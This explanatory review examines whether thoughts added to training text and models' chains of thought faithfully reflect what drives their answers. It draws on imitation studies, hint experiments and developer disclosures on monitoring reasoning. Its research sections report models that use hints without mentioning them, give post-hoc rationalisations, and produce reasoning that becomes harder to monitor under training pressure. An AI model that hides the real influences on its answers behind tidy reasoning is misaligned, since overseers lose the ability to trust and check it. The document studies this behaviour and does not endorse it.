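Training pushes a model more strongly to use a thought when the thought makes the next words easier to predict than they were from the earlier text alone. In the divisibility example, the loss on "890" fell from 1.28 to 0.11 when the algebra came first, so a model that ignored the algebra would have a much higher loss. Suppose that 95% of drug reports with a placebo group call the benefit modest, rising to 96% after a thought about the small difference between the groups. Using the thought then lowers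 the loss on "modest" only from 0.051 to 0.041. A model could write a sensible remark about the 8% every time and still choose "modest" because drug reports usually use that word.

The position of the thought matters too. Wang and colleagues appended each thought to the end of its document, so their model was not trained to use a thought when continuing the document. Tan and colleagues put thoughts inside the text, written by a teacher that could see the words that came next. This may make the student depend more on its thoughts, since a thought that hints at the next words is very useful for predicting them.

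Even a thought that influences the text may leave out other influences. Suppose a student model has learned that companies praise their own drugs, so it continues a report from a company's website with praise. Its thought discusses trial results, as its teacher's thoughts did, but doesn't mention the website's influence, because the teacher commented on the report without access to the student's internal computation.

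Another problem with Westerberg's fixed declarations is that the model can learn to write them even if they have no effect on what follows. Because the same declarations open every thought, they can mark where a thought begins, but they can't help the model distinguish one continuation from another.

### An agent that announced its plans

The nearest direct test is *Thought Cloning* (Hu and Clune, 2023), which trained an agent to imitate a demonstrator's thoughts along with its actions. The agent was not a language model trained on documents. It moved through a simulated grid of nine rooms and could see only a small area in front of it. It received missions such as putting a key next to the blue ball and then picking up the green key.

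The demonstrator was a hand-written program that solves these missions. Hu and Clune used fixed rules to translate its internal plan into short sentences, such as "open red door to explore", and collected a million demonstrations. They also inserted random thoughts and actions to imitate the noise in real recordings of people thinking aloud.

The agent had two parts. One wrote a thought, and the other chose an action after receiving that thought. At each step $t$, training reduced

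$$-2 \log p(\text{thought}_t \mid \text{mission, observations, earlier thoughts}) - \log p(\text{action}_t \mid \text{mission, observations, thought}_t)$$

so imitating the thoughts counted twice as much as imitating the actions.

To measure transparency, Hu and Clune counted how often the agent announced an action in its thoughts before carrying it out. They left out simple movement and counted actions such as picking up an object or opening a door. The agent scored close to 100%, even on missions much harder than those in training, though the published heatmap doesn't give exact values.

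Hu and Clune also replaced the agent's thoughts with the solver's, and the agent then completed nearly every mission, including the hardest ones, where it had often failed with its own thoughts. The thoughts must therefore have guided its actions. Agreement alone would not have shown this, because both parts could have worked out the same plan separately. An early version of the agent also followed a wrong thought. It mistakenly decided to pick up a blue box and kept trying until it ran out of time. The researchers had trained it only with correct thoughts, so it had never practised recovering from a wrong one.

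The researchers also tested whether reading the agent's thoughts could prevent unwanted actions. They declared an action forbidden, such as touching anything red, and stopped the agent whenever its thoughts included a plan to take that action. This prevented almost all violations, even when the forbidden action was picking up the object that the mission asked for.

So thoughts learned by imitation can cause an agent's actions, at least when the agent is designed to act on them. The solver's thoughts accurately recorded the plan behind its actions, whereas a teacher commenting on a web page has to guess what the page's author was thinking. The agent's thoughts were also short instructions that matched particular actions, which left little room for unmentioned motives. Hu and Clune hoped to train later agents on videos of people talking while they work, but warned that such agents might also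 learn people's "false yet persuasive rationalizations".

### Students that copy explanations

Training a language model on a teacher's explanations is closer to thought-augmented training. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SCOTT*, warned that a student trained this way may treat the explanation and the answer as separate tasks. It can often guess the answer from patterns in the question without using its explanation.

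Poor explanations encourage this. Asked whether someone with back pain would enjoy picking strawberries, a teacher model explained, "The back is a part of the body. The back is not a fruit." It then concluded that they wouldn't. In a sample of 100 explanations by GPT-3, the researchers found that 42% added nothing to the question and 37% didn't justify the answer.

To address this, they had the teacher also write explanations for wrong answers. The student had to give whichever answer the explanation supported, right or wrong. The question no longer determined the answer, so the student had to use the explanation. They scored the students by how many percentage points an explanation added to another model's accuracy in predicting the student's answer to the same question.

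Even students trained by ordinary imitation often scored much higher than the teacher did when it explained and answered questions itself. Training with wrong answers raised the students' scores further and left their accuracy about the same. Larger students were more accurate but more likely to give explanations that didn't match their answers.

*Improve Student's Reasoning Generalizability through Cascading Decomposed CoTs Distillation* (2024) used the same kind of score. Students trained by ordinary imitation averaged 35.3, and their teacher scored 38.7. A method called Step-by-step scored only 3.25, most likely because it trains the student to produce the explanation and the answer as separate outputs. Imitation can therefore teach a student to write explanations that fit its answers if the training connects the two, although even a perfect fit doesn't show that the explanation caused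 the answer.

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, tested more directly whether reasoning changes a model's answer. They asked models for an answer before any reasoning and again after each step. The multiple-choice questions covered common sense, science and law-school admission problems. Three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 changed their first answer in 65% of cases. Instruction-tuned models did so in 25% of cases, and models trained to reason by reinforcement learning in 24%.

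The distilled models clearly depended more on their reasoning, but they were also much less certain at the start, perhaps because they had little practice in answering immediately during training. The instruction-tuned models were often just as accurate in the end. Some of the 65% may therefore be due to the distilled models' weak first guesses.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* may contain more evidence of the same kind. In the 32- and 70-billion-parameter models it calls "DeepSeek-R1", individual steps were necessary to the answer 91–93% of the time in mathematics and 36–40% of the time when judging whether a text was positive or negative. These results probably show the effect of imitation rather than reinforcement learning, which the paper credits, because the models DeepSeek released at those two sizes learned by copying the output of the full DeepSeek-R1, which is far larger.

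Even when a model's answer depended on its reasoning, the reasoning wasn't always a complete account of how the model reached that answer. Lewis-Lim and colleagues planted hints, and in some distilled models the reasoning gradually raised the probability of the hinted answer without ever mentioning the hint. By contrast, the models trained by reinforcement learning sometimes acknowledged a hint even though they had favoured the hinted answer before they began to reason.

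Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, found that instruction-tuned models often settle on an answer before writing any reasoning. A simple classifier could predict the final answer from a model's internal activity before the reasoning began. On most tasks it scored above 0.9, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Pushing the activity in the direction the classifier had identified often reversed the answer, usually far more often than an equally strong push in an unrelated direction. If a model trained on added thoughts behaves this way, its thoughts will seem to lead to an answer that it had already chosen.

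The distilled models copied reasoning about questions that have an answer, which most web pages lack, so their results are probably the favourable case.

### What rewards do to written reasoning

Reasoning models seem to describe the influence of hints on their answers more often than ordinary models do. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, added several kinds of hint to MMLU questions. The table shows how often, as a percentage, each model described a hint's influence when the hint changed its answer, not counting cases where it just repeated the hint.

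| Hint | QwQ-32B-Preview | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | DeepSeek-R1 | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor favours the answer | 47 | 68 | 59 | 13 |
| A black square marks it, as in the worked examples | 17 | 35 | 25 | 3 |
| A long argument supports it | 16 | 47 | 34 | 2 |
| The conversation shows it as the model's own earlier answer | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

DeepSeek-V3, which shares a base model with DeepSeek-R1, described the professor's influence only 7% of the time. When a user objected to an answer and asked "Are you sure?", almost none of the models, reasoning or ordinary, attributed their changed answers to the objection.

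Chua and Evans suspect that the difference comes from what developers reward. DeepSeek-R1's developers rewarded it mainly for right answers, regardless of its reasoning. Developers of ordinary chat models usually reward the whole response, including any reasoning, using a model that predicts what people prefer. A tidy argument may score better than an admission that the model is deferring to a professor. Chua and Evans couldn't test the reward models that developers use, so they had GPT-4o score the responses. It strongly preferred those that didn't mention the hint's influence.

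This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. DeepSeek-R1 also learned from examples of long reasoning, which may have taught it to discuss everything in the prompt. The Qwen models are even less closely matched, because the ordinary model had more than twice as many parameters as the reasoning model.

*Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, by Chen and colleagues, tracked faithfulness during training with outcome rewards. According to Young, faithfulness rose modestly and then levelled off. Chen and colleagues also found that when reinforcement learning made models exploit hints more, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. An outcome reward reinforces using a hint but gives nothing extra for mentioning it.

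A longer chain of thought isn't necessarily more transparent either. Chen and colleagues found that reasoning that omitted a hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it. Young's study found no consistent relationship between length and faithfulness across 12 models.

In Young's study, newer models acknowledged hints more often than older ones from the same developer. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so more often than DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3.5-27B did so 68.3% of the time, compared with 56.3% for QwQ-32B. Young attributes such differences mainly to training, but the models also differ in other ways, so the comparisons don't isolate its effect.

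The rewards used with ordinary text may be better than plain imitation at training a model to use its thoughts. In *RLP*, a thought earns nothing unless it affects the prediction. But *RLP* doesn't reward the model for mentioning everything that influenced the prediction.

Rewards can also make written reasoning less informative. Davies and Bearman (2026) note in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that penalising the content of the reasoning can hide a behaviour without removing it.

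### Training for faithfulness itself

Developers could instead reward faithfulness directly. *Position* (2026) points out that many tests of faithfulness can also serve as training objectives. For example, researchers can change a factor that the model called decisive and check whether its answer changes as its reasoning implies. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) aims to make the information needed for the answer pass through the written reasoning instead of going straight from the question to the answer, and calls this a promising route to more faithful models.

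The method from *SCOTT* could be adapted to added thoughts. A teacher would write thoughts leading to two different continuations of the same passage, and the student would have to produce the continuation that matches the thought it received. The student would then need the thought even when the passage has an obvious continuation. However, half the continuations would be invented, which is a drawback if the model is also supposed to learn facts from its training text.

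Any such training needs a separate test, because a model rewarded for mentioning professors' opinions may learn to mention professors but still omit influences that nobody thought to include in the training.

### What developers measure and publish

Developers of the most capable models now publish some measurements of their models' written reasoning, but they define and test the same properties in different ways. Davies and Bearman propose five things that every developer should disclose. They audited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, using published research and documents available up to mid-October 2026. They gave all three companies the same grades.

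| Disclosure | What developers would provide | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Raw reasoning and relevant details of the model's design, for approved outsiders | Partial |
| Naturalness | A score from 0 to 4 for how easily a person can follow the reasoning | Partial |
| Faithfulness | Results of hint tests and of tests that alter or paraphrase the reasoning | Partial |
| Detection | The share of harmful actions that a monitor misses | Partial |
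| Uplift | How much better a monitor does when it can read the reasoning | Full |

Uplift is the most practical of these measures. If a monitor catches 60% of harmful actions by watching only what a model does, and 85% when it can also read the reasoning, the uplift is 25 points. OpenAI was the first to report uplift with a standard release, in the March 2026 system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking. A high uplift means the reasoning contains useful warnings, even if it leaves out much of what determined an answer.

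Reporting on faithfulness is less developed. Anthropic includes a score for unfaithful thinking in an automated audit of its models' behaviour, and OpenAI publishes its own tests. Google DeepMind has studied faithfulness in research papers but doesn't report it systematically in its safety reports. Most published figures come from the companies' private tests, which outsiders can't easily repeat.

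In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of its earlier models. Google DeepMind also said its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, was harder to monitor than its predecessors, but that its reasoning was still readable and informative.

These disclosures don't show whether adding thoughts to training text makes a difference. Davies and Bearman considered asking developers what reasoning data they train on, but gave the idea 12 points out of 25, one of the lowest scores among their 21 candidates, partly because nobody has fully established how the mix of training data affects the quality of a model's reasoning. They do want developers to report faithfulness before and after post-training. If developers also disclosed which base models had trained on added thoughts, the measurements taken before post-training could provide the first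 real evidence on the question.
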